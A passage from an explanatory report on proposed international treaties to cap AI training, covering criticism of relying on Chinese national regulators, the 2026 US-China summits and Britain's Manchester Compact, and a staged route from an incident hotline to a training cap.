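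They only assert what Beijing intends, but the asymmetry they describe is real. An American company can't easily ignore American law, and journalists and employees would expose some of those that tried. The objection is strongest against plans that leave enforcement to each government. The MIRI draft at least assumes that the two powers will suspect each other, and it gives American inspectors a role inside China.

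### *A Narrow Path* and Chinese regulators

One critic examined that weakness in detail in an essay that began at a policy event co-hosted by ControlAI. *A Narrow Path* calls for national regulators to be adequately independent of political decisions. The critic replied that Chinese regulators answer to the Party and come under pressure from local governments and favoured companies. The essay describes a hypothetical regulator that follows the treaty at first, then overlooks the occasional underreported training run or rigged model test, until a laboratory is well on its way to superintelligence.

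Its best evidence comes from air pollution. Between 2013 and 2017, officials in Hebei and Shandong protected local industry by underreporting emissions and disabling monitors. The cheating declined only when Beijing sent its own inspectors, who bypassed the local authorities. A province with a prized AI company might protect it in the same way. The critic also cites the Ant Group affair of 2020, but that example is less helpful because the authorities stopped a powerful company's share sale, which shows that political control can make enforcement stricter as well as weaker.

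The critic would therefore give up on independent regulators and aim for competent ones subject to outside checks, as in China's civil nuclear industry. Regulators there belong to Party-led ministries but work alongside IAEA inspectors, and by most accounts the system is a success. Party committees inside AI companies could even help enforce the rules, if the leadership wanted that.

China currently depends on foreign technology for its best chips, which gives it a reason to comply. As its own industry improves, it will have less to lose by breaking the agreement. The critic, who thinks *A Narrow Path* deals with this too late, would offer China access to chips and a leading role in the planned international laboratory from the start. The essay also warns against ruling China out as a partner, since the United States and its AI companies may be the larger obstacle.

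Tolga Bilge and Dave Kasten, who co-wrote the plan, commented on the essay before publication. The criticism applies equally to the first steps of Aguirre's plan and to the 2023 treaty, which also rely on national authorities.

### How far governments had come by December 2026

The American and Chinese presidents met three times in 2026. In Beijing in May, they discussed AI guardrails but signed nothing, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026). In Washington in September, Xi Jinping wanted AI to remain under human control and Donald Trump resisted new curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

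Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, lists two results of that meeting, an AI dialogue and further discussion of a system for notifying each other of incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) describes the notification system as settled. The White House also announced that the leaders would call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". This could confuse later negotiators, since the draft agreements use that term for something nobody has built and would ban it.

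The US and Chinese presidents agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI and discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a television interviewer the next day that they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither report mentions a cap on training or a register of chips.

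The United States tightened its restrictions on chip exports to China just before the Shenzhen meeting, and Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, counts AI chips among the big unresolved disputes. Washington is already denying chips, as MIRI recommends, but it is denying them to China, the country MIRI most needs as a partner.

Britain has published more. On 30 November the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) set out a "Manchester Compact", which Andy Burnham hopes to agree during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. It has four aims:

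- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- The public can trust that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the wrong hands.

The announcement contains no cap and no register. Its second and third aims come closest to the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which relies on audits, but the announcement gives auditors no power to stop a training run. Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, and these could be more specific.

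Britain is also putting international agreement ahead of a dedicated AI law at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Other countries could have copied such a law. Krasodomski (2026) writes in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that the British plan needs the United States and China to take part. The same is true of every draft in this field.

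### From a hotline to a ban

Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to adopt their agreement in one step. An appendix describes a route to adoption that they call hypothetical. First, the American and Chinese leaders would issue a joint declaration ruling out certain uses of AI, such as starting cyberattacks on power grids and hospitals. Both countries would also begin tracking chips and developing verification methods.

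In the second stage, senior officials would get secure lines to each other. Each year the two governments would confidentially exchange the purpose of their most consequential AI systems and the locations and capacities of the data centres behind them, but not weights or algorithms. They would also warn each other before very large training runs. Negotiations on a cap would begin only in the third stage, while inspectors test their methods, and the cap would take effect in the fourth. Two later stages cover making superintelligence safe and then, eventually, building it.

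By this scheme, the two countries had started on the first stage by December 2026 and borrowed one item, the incident channel, from the second. Exchanging data-centre locations would be the natural next step, because it would give both sides the beginnings of a register without requiring either to stop any training.

A staged approach is slow. The START treaty followed nine years of intermittent negotiation. If training methods kept improving threefold each year for that long, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what takes about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP today, and the draft's cap would no longer protect anyone. Governments could save some of those years by testing inspections now, before they agree on a number for the cap.
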